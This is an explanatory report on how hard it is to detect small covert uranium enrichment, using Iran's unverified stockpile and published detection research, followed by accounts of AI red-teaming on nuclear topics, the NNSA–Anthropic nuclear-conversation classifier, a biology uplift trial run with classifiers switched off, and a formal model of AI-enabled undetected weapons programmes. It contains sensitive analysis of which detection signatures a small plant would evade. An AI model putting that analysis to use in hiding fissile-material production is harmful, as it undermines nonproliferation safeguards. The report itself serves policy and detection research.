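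Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). That stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and had already undergone most of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade.

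By November 2026 the UN's nuclear agency could not say where any of Iran's highly enriched uranium was. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the strikes, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* notes that guidelines call for monthly checks on such highly enriched material. By November, nearly 17 months had passed without one. Inspectors had been allowed back to the Bushehr power plant but not to the enrichment sites.

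None of this proves that Iran has moved the uranium or is making a weapon. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). But the agency cannot check this, and it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Foreign intelligence agencies may know more than they have said.

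Satellite images have shown activity at underground sites but not its purpose. They showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. In November 2026 the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported on another underground site, which the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, had studied in satellite images. The images were enough to date the first earthworks to within a few days in December 2025, but not to establish what the site was for. The institute suggested missiles or other weapons and could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

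The strikes damaged Iran's ability to produce more material, but they also led to the end of the inspections that had tracked what it already had. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for the agency's lack of knowledge and says that Iran will not give detailed information about its sites while it faces bombing (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). A government that expects inspection data to help its enemies choose targets has a reason to withhold it.

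A stockpile is also harder to find than a plant, because stored uranium needs no enrichment hall, power supply or large staff. Most of the clues that exposed earlier programmes therefore disappear once the material has been made. The United States is now offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests it still expects to learn things from people that it cannot learn from satellites.

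## What detection methods could see of a smaller plant

Nuclear material is hard to find once it exists, so the best chance of catching a new producer is during production. Enrichment is only one step. A government also has to obtain uranium, purify it, usually convert it to a gas, and turn the enriched product into metal. A better separator, whether designed by a person or an AI system, could make the enrichment plant much smaller but would change the other steps much less. Published studies suggest that existing detection methods are already poor at finding small enrichment plants.

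### The building

*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) considers a plant that makes 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, slightly less than one significant quantity. With an older type of centrifuge, the plant would cover about 500 square metres and draw about 200 kilowatts. Habib judges that such a plant would be very hard to find in satellite images. Images of Pakistan's Kahuta plant were good enough to estimate the scale of enrichment there, but analysts already knew where to look.

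Satellites have improved a great deal since then. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that one commercial fleet of 21 satellites can photograph a chosen place six times a day on average, showing details half a metre across. Another fleet photographs the whole Earth daily in less detail. Because of darkness and cloud, ordinary cameras can photograph land only about 30% of the time, but radar satellites can work at any time.

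More frequent satellite images make it easier to notice construction and deliveries, but they don't show what is under a roof. Kemp (2008) writes in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* that centrifuge plants have no features that would distinguish them from other industrial buildings in overhead images. Montgomery is more hopeful about satellite images, and points out that independent analysts have used them to find new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. But missile fields, unlike a small enrichment plant, are large and distinctive. Shrinking the plant further, even to the 300 square metres of Snyder's laser plant, would therefore make little difference to how easily satellites could detect it.

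### Electricity and heat

Almost all the electricity that an enrichment plant uses ends up as heat. Kemp told MIT News that infrared satellites can look for waste heat leaving buildings or entering rivers and oceans. Habib's plant would produce little heat, since it would use 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. *Uranium Signatures*, a general guide to the clues that nuclear plants leave, suggests that satellites could detect a rise of about 0.1°C in a modest-sized river. Warming a river that flows at ten cubic metres a second by that much takes about four megawatts, some twenty times what Habib's plant would use.

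Satellites can detect smaller sources if they are hot enough. *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (Payne Institute, 2025) reports that two satellites recorded a two-megawatt heat source about 3 km from Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, shortly before American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025. The source's estimated temperature was more than 900°C, which is much easier to pick out at night than a slightly warm roof. It still gave off ten times as much heat as Habib's plant would.

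The best evidence for thermal detection comes from North Korea, where Montgomery writes that heat led to the probable discovery of a secret enrichment site at Kangson. He adds that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. However, he doesn't say how much power Kangson used, and foreign governments were already watching North Korea closely, so the case doesn't show how small a plant the method could find in a country that nobody suspected.

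Newer thermal satellites have so far proved useful mainly at known sites. The National's *Live updates* (2026) reported that images from the company SatVu showed increased activity at Yongbyon, where river water cools the reactors. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that thermal satellites can reveal heat from reactors or enrichment plants, and cite Fetter and Sankaran. But Fetter and Sankaran focus mainly on nuclear deterrence and discuss infrared satellites as a way to detect missile launches. A missile's exhaust is far easier to recognise than the heat from a small enrichment plant.

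More efficient enrichment would produce even less heat, and in principle separating isotopes takes far less energy than centrifuges use. In a reactor, by contrast, the fission that supplies neutrons for making plutonium also releases a lot of heat. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) says that thermal images can give a rough estimate of some reactors' power. But satellites have a narrow field of view, so analysts need some idea of where to look, even for reactors.

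Centrifuge motors also emit weak electromagnetic fields. Habib modelled these fields, checked the model against a small computer-fan motor and concluded that long-range detection was impossible. The modelled fields could be detected from about 3 km away at best, and ten times as many centrifuges would increase that distance by only about half.

### Traces in the air and on surfaces

A gas leak would be more distinctive than heat, but centrifuge plants leak very little. Most of their pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in. In 2008 Kemp wrote that there was no publicly known way to identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

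He proposed looking instead for the conversion plant that makes uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Parts of a conversion plant operate above atmospheric pressure, so they leak outwards. Ordinary dust contains natural uranium, which would hide a small leak. But uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a compound that natural dust does not contain.

Scaling from records of one American conversion plant of the 1960s, Kemp estimated that a plant supplying enough gas for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would leak about 10 grams a day. He then simulated the plume's spread across Texas using past weather data. At 200 to 300 km from the plant, the compound would make up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air. Many laboratory methods are that sensitive, but he could not identify one that would certainly work for this compound in such mixed samples.

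Kemp did not test the method in the field, and he presents it as a possibility that needs more research. It would work only if his leakage estimate is reasonable, other conversion plants in the region do not produce enough of the same compound to confuse the results, and someone develops a sensitive enough test. A large accident would be easier to detect, but inspectors cannot count on one.

Eight years later, Kemp reported in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting nuclear programmes from environmental traces. He attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and the possibility of countermeasures. More research could improve the prospects, but he expected long-term verification to depend on other methods. Habib had also warned that costs could rise sharply with the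 area covered, so most proposals would sample only selected parts of a region.

Samples taken inside or next to a building are much more informative. They exposed South Korea's plutonium experiment 15 years after it took place. A more efficient plant would not weaken this evidence much, since a particle of highly enriched uranium is suspicious whatever machine produced it. However, inspectors can collect these samples only if they get access to the right building.

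The reactors used to make plutonium also release small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton, and MIT News says that governments already use detectors to look for these gases. But *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* says that reprocessing plants and factories making radioactive isotopes for other purposes can release them too. Enrichment doesn't produce these gases because it doesn't involve fission.

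### Uranium supply and conversion

A better separator would still need uranium, but possibly less of it. Kemp's 2008 article estimates that a programme making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might use 20 tonnes of natural uranium if it were short of enrichment capacity. With plenty of capacity, it could need only 3.7 tonnes, because it could extract more of the uranium-235 from each tonne. No separator could use much less than three tonnes, because it takes about that much natural uranium to supply the uranium-235 in the product.

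Cheaper enrichment could therefore reduce the signatures of mining, transport and conversion as well as those of the enrichment plant. If leakage from conversion falls in proportion to the uranium processed, Kemp's 10 grams a day would fall to about 3 in his most economical case, making the plume harder to detect at a distance.

The programme would still have to obtain several tonnes of uranium. Kemp argues that if the IAEA monitored every known plant that makes uranium hexafluoride and knew of all imports, a secret programme would have to buy the gas on the black market or build a hidden conversion plant. Finding such a plant would be strong evidence of secret enrichment, even if nobody had located the centrifuges.

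Centrifuges and SILEX use uranium hexafluoride gas. CSIS writes that any enrichment technology must start with this gas, but South Korea's laser experiments used a vapour of uranium atoms instead. If AI discovered a process that did not use the gas, Kemp's method could not detect a plant that used it. The process would still need tonnes of purified uranium, which somebody would have to mine, import or take from existing stocks.

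After enrichment, a programme that uses the gas has to convert the product into metal. This step handles only tens of kilograms, so it needs much less space than the earlier conversion. However, any particles that escape are highly enriched uranium, which is much better evidence than natural uranium.

More exotic production methods also need raw material. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) considers a small fusion device whose neutrons could make 3.5 kg of plutonium a year, less than half a significant quantity. It concludes that secret production would not be credible, partly because the device would need tonnes of controlled material and partly because the operation would be readily visible. Better fusion technology might make the operation less visible, but it would still need uranium.

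### Purchases and people

Whether purchases attract attention depends more on what a programme buys than on how efficient its plant is. A smaller plant needs fewer parts, but one unusual order can raise suspicion. New ways of making parts may also create new warning signs. Montgomery expects a programme using 3D printers to make centrifuge parts would have to order special metal powders, unless it could make them itself. Export controls already cover some of these powders.

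An AI-designed process could therefore give less warning than centrifuges even if the plant were no smaller, or more warning if it needed rare materials. Nobody can tell which is more likely without knowing the process.

Nobody has a good way to calculate how likely an employee is to reveal a secret programme. Kemp's one-bomb-a-year centrifuge plant would need so few people that the rest of the chain might employ more than the plant. Allison and Herzog warn that AI might replace some of the skilled people a programme needs. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study based on consultations with specialists, lists human expertise, materials and specialised facilities as things weapons programmes have traditionally relied on. AI would have to replace people throughout the chain, not only designers, before informants stopped being a serious risk to a secret programme.

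### AI applied to images and trade data

AI could also help the people looking for secret plants. Montgomery sees promise in software that picks out anomalies for human analysts to check. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. These tools could connect clues that mean little separately, such as an unusual order and new construction at the buyer's address.

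Published tests fall far short of this prospect. Montgomery describes an attempt to use machine learning to identify nuclear weapons-related activity from news articles. The software failed to spot known risks, which should have been easier to find than unknown ones. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes a project in which image analysts and student researchers combined thermal images with ordinary satellite photographs and other public information. It says the visual signs are so subtle and varied that no existing method can automatically determine whether a site is making nuclear weapons.

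Other research starts with a known plant. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulated a plant that normally sold low-enriched uranium but might begin diverting highly enriched uranium. The software looked for changes in the usual pattern of shipment times and power use, and the paper reported that it compared well with standard statistical methods. But the software first had to learn that pattern from a period known to be free of diversion, and investigators have no such period for a plant they haven't found.

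Machine learning has better data to learn from for detecting nuclear tests than for detecting secret enrichment plants. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors for tests uses it to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Models can be trained on records of many earthquakes and hundreds of past tests, but only a handful of secret enrichment plants have ever been discovered, and the next one might use a different process.

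False alarms would be a problem even for accurate software. If it examined 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which contained a secret plant, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the secret plant, investigators would need other evidence to pick it out. An unusual purchase or a tip from an informant could narrow the list, so AI is likely to be more useful for following up a lead than for searching a whole country.

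### Limits on inspectors

The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) found that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence. It treated undeclared stocks and secret production as a separate challenge. Undeclared sites are harder to monitor largely because inspectors may not know which building to ask about and have no right to search a country freely.

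The Additional Protocol helps only in countries that accept it. Countries can still refuse inspectors access, as South Korea did at its laser centre, or cut off nearly all access, as Iran has. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch places that inspectors cannot enter, but a suspicious satellite image may be inconclusive until someone can take a sample inside.

Tight budgets and institutional caution also limit what inspectors can do. Allison and Herzog say that detector development is underfunded and that promising software may sit unused for years because of bureaucracy, commercial secrecy, concerns about sovereignty or the need to validate it. Validation takes time for good reason, since a false accusation could damage an inspection agency's credibility. Similar caution helped delay the IAEA's response to the plutonium traces in Seoul.

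Allison and Herzog also note that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. The discovery of the Khan network, for example, led to better analysis of trade and shipping. They assume this pattern in their model of a race between concealment and detection. It also means that a new production method might be in use before inspectors have a way to look for it.

### How the footprint changes with output

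A plant's footprint depends at least as much on how much material a government wants as on how good its enrichment technology is. The table uses Habib's figures for floor area and power, and Holdren's for uranium, as a rough guide to a plant that supplies enough material for one weapon a year. It scales these figures up for a larger plant, and scales area and power down for a hypothetical separator ten times as compact and efficient.

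| | Centrifuges, one weapon's worth a year | Centrifuges, ten weapons' worth a year | Imaginary separator, one weapon's worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area of enrichment plant | 500 square metres | 5,000 square metres | 50 square metres |
| Power used for enrichment | 200 kilowatts | 2,000 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts |
| Natural uranium needed each year | About 6 tonnes | About 60 tonnes | At least 3 tonnes |

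The argument that a secret programme would still leave detectable traces is fairly strong for one making about ten weapons a year. It would need a steady supply of uranium, a substantial conversion plant and many workers, and it would place more orders that might attract attention. Its enrichment plant could look like an ordinary factory, but investigators would have several other ways to find the programme.

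The argument is weaker for a programme making one weapon a year. It would still have a footprint, but published research doesn't show that anyone could reliably recognise it in a country where they had no other reason to look. This is already true with centrifuges, so investigators would lose little useful evidence if the imaginary separator produced less heat and took up less floor space. Inventions that needed less uranium, avoided conversion to gas, used ordinary goods or required far fewer people would be more worrying.

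A government that already has low-enriched uranium would leave an even smaller footprint. It would not have to mine or convert new material, and if the stock was already enriched to the level of reactor fuel, most of the separative work would be done. If the stock is under safeguards, inspectors should be able to detect its removal as long as they can check the accounts. If they have already lost track of it, as in Iran, the only new production site might be a small enrichment plant, the part of the chain that existing methods are worst at finding.

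## Tests of current AI systems on nuclear work

No published test has directly measured whether an AI system could help a team build a small enrichment plant. Most published tests check whether a language model reveals dangerous information, or whether software can recognise a suspicious conversation. The best experiment on physical work took place in a biology laboratory, with models from mid-2025.

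### What the testers have looked for

In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testers worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model in one before. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

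Government testers know nuclear secrets that a company's own staff don't, so they can tell whether a model's answer reveals something real or only sounds impressive. Anthropic says it formed the partnership because a private company would struggle to evaluate such sensitive information alone.

Because of the same secrecy, outsiders know that the tests happened but don't know the results. Firstpost reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had disclosed no findings. Anthropic's 2025 account of the partnership gave results for a new monitoring tool but none for the models. The lack of published results is not evidence of whether the models revealed secrets. A government would want to withhold the results if a model had revealed one, and might withhold them even if it hadn't, because publishing the questions could itself be dangerous. It is also unclear how much of the testing concerned enrichment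 or reprocessing, since the published accounts describe the subject broadly as nuclear weapons and proliferation.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear subjects to test o1, a model from 2024. It gave them a version that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, which was sensible because refusals would hide what the model knew. But questioning a chatbot mostly measures its knowledge and its ability to plan. It doesn't show whether a team that followed the answers would get a plant working any sooner. The model is also several generations old now.

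### The nuclear classifier

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. They announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into software.

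They tested the classifier on invented prompts, which protected both the government's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless questions. The three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear questions could still flag none of those 80. In real use, most nuclear questions are harmless, since students, engineers and people following the news ask far more of them than weapon-builders do.

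Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. It also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the company's promise security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is reasonable for secrets about weapon design but weaker for material production, where much of the useful help would be ordinary engineering advice that a model could give without classified data.

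The classifier's 96% accuracy measures how well it sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone whose conversation it missed.

### How the companies treat nuclear risk

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked nuclear threats in the same category as chemical, biological and radiological ones. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of "Research Categories", along with subjects such as AI systems that copy themselves.

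OpenAI said that the areas on this list could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still working on threat models and tests for them. It gave the same explanation for the whole list, so it is unclear from this explanation whether the difficulty of getting fissile material influenced the decision.

Nuclear risk reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats and was published to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. But OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Mentioning the risk in a legal document also doesn't show that the company has a good test for it.

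Anthropic's stated concern is knowledge, and it says it needs to watch whether its models could give users dangerous technical information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, puts more emphasis on material. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, an update it published in January 2026, says that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. It therefore suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models.

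The advice to pay less attention to the models is good where terrorists are concerned, since they would probably have to steal their material. It is less helpful for deciding whether AI could make material easier to produce, because it assumes that material is hard to get. If AI made it easier to get, there would be less reason to follow the advice.

### Workshops on theft and sabotage

The Forum based its update on workshops it ran in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear security specialists and AI developers discussed how a model might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. They chose these subjects partly to avoid weapons development, which is hard to discuss without classified information. The update's main finding, that AI may speed up existing threats more than it creates new ones, is therefore about theft and sabotage, not enrichment.

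In the Vienna Center's own report on the workshops, Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning the attack and carrying it out. They report general agreement that AI would help most with the first two stages. At the best-protected sites, an attacker would probably still have to get inside. They also conclude that the nuclear security community will have to do most of the work of reducing the risk, partly because some developers release their models for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards from those models.

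The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and its members benefit from a conclusion that assigns most of the work to others. Lackner and Kara describe their research as independent, and their argument about downloadable models is sound regardless of who funded it. The larger weakness is that both documents summarise expert discussion. Nobody at the workshops measured what a model could do, and the Forum lists shared methods for testing nuclear security risks as future work.

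### What specialists expect AI to do for production

In *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) surveyed how civilian industry uses AI and asked which uses could carry over to enrichment and reprocessing. Software that warns of a failing machine or adjusts a process to increase its output could carry over fairly easily, but both kinds need data from the equipment concerned. One enrichment example they cite dates from 2002, so this use of AI is much older than chatbots.

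They thought automated discovery, in which AI finds a new method by itself, had the most potential because it might one day produce new ways of separating isotopes. In 2023 it was still at an early stage in nuclear science, and they found few applications ready even for feasibility studies. They assessed what was plausible but did not test any of it.

Existing producers would benefit first from the uses that He and Degtyarev considered most mature, because those uses need data from a working plant. A company with thousands of centrifuges has years of records that could be used to train software to recognise normal operation, while a government building its first plant has none. He and Degtyarev suggest that governments control the transfer of such data, because AI algorithms are already available everywhere.

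In a later study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists. They received between 20 and 42 answers to each main nuclear question, mostly from people in the United States and allied countries. The respondents thought AI could help to optimise enrichment and fix problems with it, but that scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit the benefit. Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because people who already have skills and resources would gain most from it. They state that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

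A table later in the same report, however, says that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could help to shorten timelines, shrink the production footprint and avoid detection, which would presumably lower costs and risks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first statement describes AI at the time and the table describes what might come. The report looked five to ten years ahead, and it says AI's role could expand dramatically if AI mastered basic physics and chemistry or gained capable robots.

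Several interviewees also doubted that weapons programmes would want to experiment. Most governments and groups have kept to methods they know, and a new process may fail. Pakistan's trouble with its more advanced centrifuge supports this caution. A government that thinks this way would use AI to get ordinary centrifuges working and leave invention to others with more time and money.

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day exercise at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which teams of researchers tried language models on civilian nuclear energy problems. The models were good at surveying the literature and planning research. They had more trouble with new materials and advanced simulation code, and experts had to check their work. One day is too short to see whether any of the ideas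 would have worked, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, the users were professionals, as they would be in a government programme.

### From advice to physical work

The best evidence on whether AI advice helps people do unfamiliar laboratory work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

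Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all the tasks, AI made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

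The main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate of a modest benefit is more informative, although the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

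Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because much of the skill is easier to watch than to read about. Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most specialised analysis, and a novice would have difficulty noticing these errors.

The trial's results apply only loosely to nuclear work. Hong and colleagues gave every volunteer a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a lab. In producing fissile material, building the plant and obtaining the uranium are most of the work. The volunteers also worked alone for eight weeks, while an enrichment programme takes a team of specialists years.

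Some of the differences suggest that AI could help a government more than it helped these volunteers. Trained people can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other studies have found AI useful to experienced researchers. The models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and the researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. (The Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's funders and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.)

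So the trial is a reason to doubt that chatbots of that generation could make amateurs competent at laboratory work in two months. It provides very little evidence about how much a newer model could help engineers like those who worked on centrifuges in Pakistan or Iran.

Robots might eventually do some of the physical work, but published laboratory projects are still working on small tasks. *LabEvolver* (2026) tested an AI-run robot on pouring measured amounts of liquid and on adjusting a solution's acidity, in some cases along with its electrical conductivity. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation. The paper calls the gap between its results and a system that people would trust with a real experiment substantial, because real laboratories have contamination, drifting equipment and unexpected failures. Better-funded projects may be further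 ahead, but building and running a chemical plant is a much bigger job than these laboratory tasks.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with an original engineering design from an AI system, since the system might only have found a design that was already in the literature. Engineers would have to build the design and run it long enough to see what broke. A second team of similar ability would have to attempt the same problem without AI, to show how much of any success was due to the engineers.

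The test could use a pump or a way of purifying water instead of uranium, as long as the problem was hard enough and had no known solution. The most useful results would be how many prototypes each team needed and how long it took. These would give some idea of how much engineering time AI could save on a project like SILEX. A good result would still somewhat overstate how much AI could help with enrichment, because much of the data in that field is secret.

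The NNSA could run a more realistic test by asking a model to improve an enrichment process and having people with access to classified designs judge the answer. It would have good reason not to publish the result, so the public may have to keep relying on indirect evidence even if the government has tested this directly.

None of the nuclear tests described above included an original design that somebody then built, so they can't show how close current systems are to producing one. AI has done well in other research, but mostly in fields where the problem is easier. The successes that He and Degtyarev listed in 2023 were in games, computer code, matrix multiplication and the structure of proteins. A computer can check a move or a piece of code in seconds, and scientists had already measured a great many protein structures for the software to learn from. A new enrichment process can't be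 checked that quickly, and there is no similarly large set of measurements to learn from.

Robots matter much less for a government than for a small group or an AI system acting on its own, because a government already has technicians and workshops and would need only the design. The first clear evidence that AI could produce such a design may therefore come from an ordinary company that uses AI to develop a difficult industrial process with far fewer prototypes than its competitors need. That result would be better evidence of whether AI could help develop a future enrichment method than a chatbot's answers to questions about nuclear weapons.

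## A formal model of AI and undetected weapons programmes, and its critics

Nobody has published a test of whether AI can help build an enrichment plant, but in 2025 Allison and Herzog modelled what might follow if AI made secret nuclear programmes easier. Their mathematical model represents the race between hiding such programmes and finding them. If AI progress is fast, it gives about a one in three chance that at least one secret weapons programme goes undetected over ten years. That figure depends heavily on an assumption about how far physical and material limits would hold back a government with very good AI, and people disagree about that assumption.

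### How the model works

The model tracks two unitless numbers over ten years, starting in 2025. P represents how well governments that secretly want nuclear weapons can avoid detection, and D represents how well everyone else can detect them. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 to start, reflecting a common view that detectors are well ahead today. The key measure is the gap, P minus D, which starts at −30.

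P rises quickly at first and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The variable t is the number of years since the start, and g sets the speed of growth. P can never exceed 120, which represents the physical and material limits that would remain even for a government with extremely good design tools.

Allison and Herzog consider three speeds, which they describe by how long P would take to double if the ceiling weren't slowing it down:

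- **Slow (36 months, g = 0.23).** This is based on how quickly technologies such as 3D printing spread. AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student.
- **Medium (25 months, g = 0.33).** This is the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its o3 model in April 2025.
- **Fast (7 months, g = 1.19).** Some AI capabilities were doubling at this rate when Allison and Herzog wrote. In this scenario, AI also helps to improve its successors.

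D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. With ordinary upgrades, it gains 5 points in year 3 and another 4 points in year 7, reaching 59. With heavy investment, it gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, reaching 82.

The model then turns the gap into a chance of detection:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

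The chance never falls below 10%, since a secret programme can always be unlucky. When D leads by 10 points, the chance is 98%. When the two are level it is 55%, and when P leads by 10 points it is only 12%. (Heavy investment also makes the change steeper, by replacing 0.4 with 0.6.)

The model's last input is how often governments try to build a weapon secretly. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years. They reason that about ten advanced states could build a weapon but haven't, and give each a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. As a check, they count four secret programmes exposed since 1991. Leaving out the two that began before then gives about 0.06 a year. The check includes only programmes that outsiders found, so the true rate could be higher. Doubling the rate would double all the basic results.

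To get the overall risk, the model multiplies the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection at each moment and adds up the results over ten years to find the expected number of undetected attempts, R. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

### The ten-year results

The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

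| AI progress | Ordinary detection upgrades | Heavy investment in detection | Ordinary upgrades, and easier concealment tempts more states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 (16%) | About 0 | 0.17 (16%) |
| Medium | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) |
| Fast | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) |

In the last column, the attempt rate is not fixed but rises as P's lead approaches and passes 40 points, and can reach four times its normal level. This reflects the possibility that two or three more states might start secret programmes if they thought nobody would notice. With fast progress, heavy investment in detection would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts from 1.44 to 0.90, which still leaves a 59% chance of at least one.

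Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progress is slow or moderate. If progress is fast, they think governments would get more from controlling the technology (for example, by restricting access to powerful AI models) or from reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

### Reproducing the results by hand

The ten-year result in the first column is close to 0.045 times the number of years left after P passes D. While D is well ahead, almost every attempt in the model is detected, so the risk barely grows. Soon after P passes D, detection falls to its 10% floor and nine in ten attempts go undetected. From then on, the risk grows by 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, each year.

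With slow AI progress, P passes D after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years and gives a result of 0.17. With medium progress, P passes D after 4.4 years and the result is 0.25. With fast progress, it does so after 1.1 years and the result is 0.40. Allison and Herzog's figures are 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40, so the date when P passes D explains their results almost entirely. Even faster AI progress would add little, because the result would be only 0.45 if P passed D on the first day.

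The same arithmetic explains why heavy investment seems to work so well against slow progress and so badly against fast progress. With fast progress, it delays the crossing by only about four months. With slow progress, it delays the crossing by four years, to just after the ten-year period ends. At the end of year ten, P is almost 80 and D is 82, and P would overtake D about four months later. Over fifteen years, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.2 instead of almost none. A four-year delay could be very useful, but in the model P eventually overtakes D in every scenario unless detectors keep improving.

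### Why the ceiling matters so much

Detection eventually falls behind because the ceiling on P is 120 and D never exceeds 82. The ceiling is supposed to represent physical and material limits, but P is far ahead of D before those limits stop it rising. In effect, the model assumes that AI can overcome the material bottleneck well enough for a secret programme to escape detection, and then calculates how soon this would happen.

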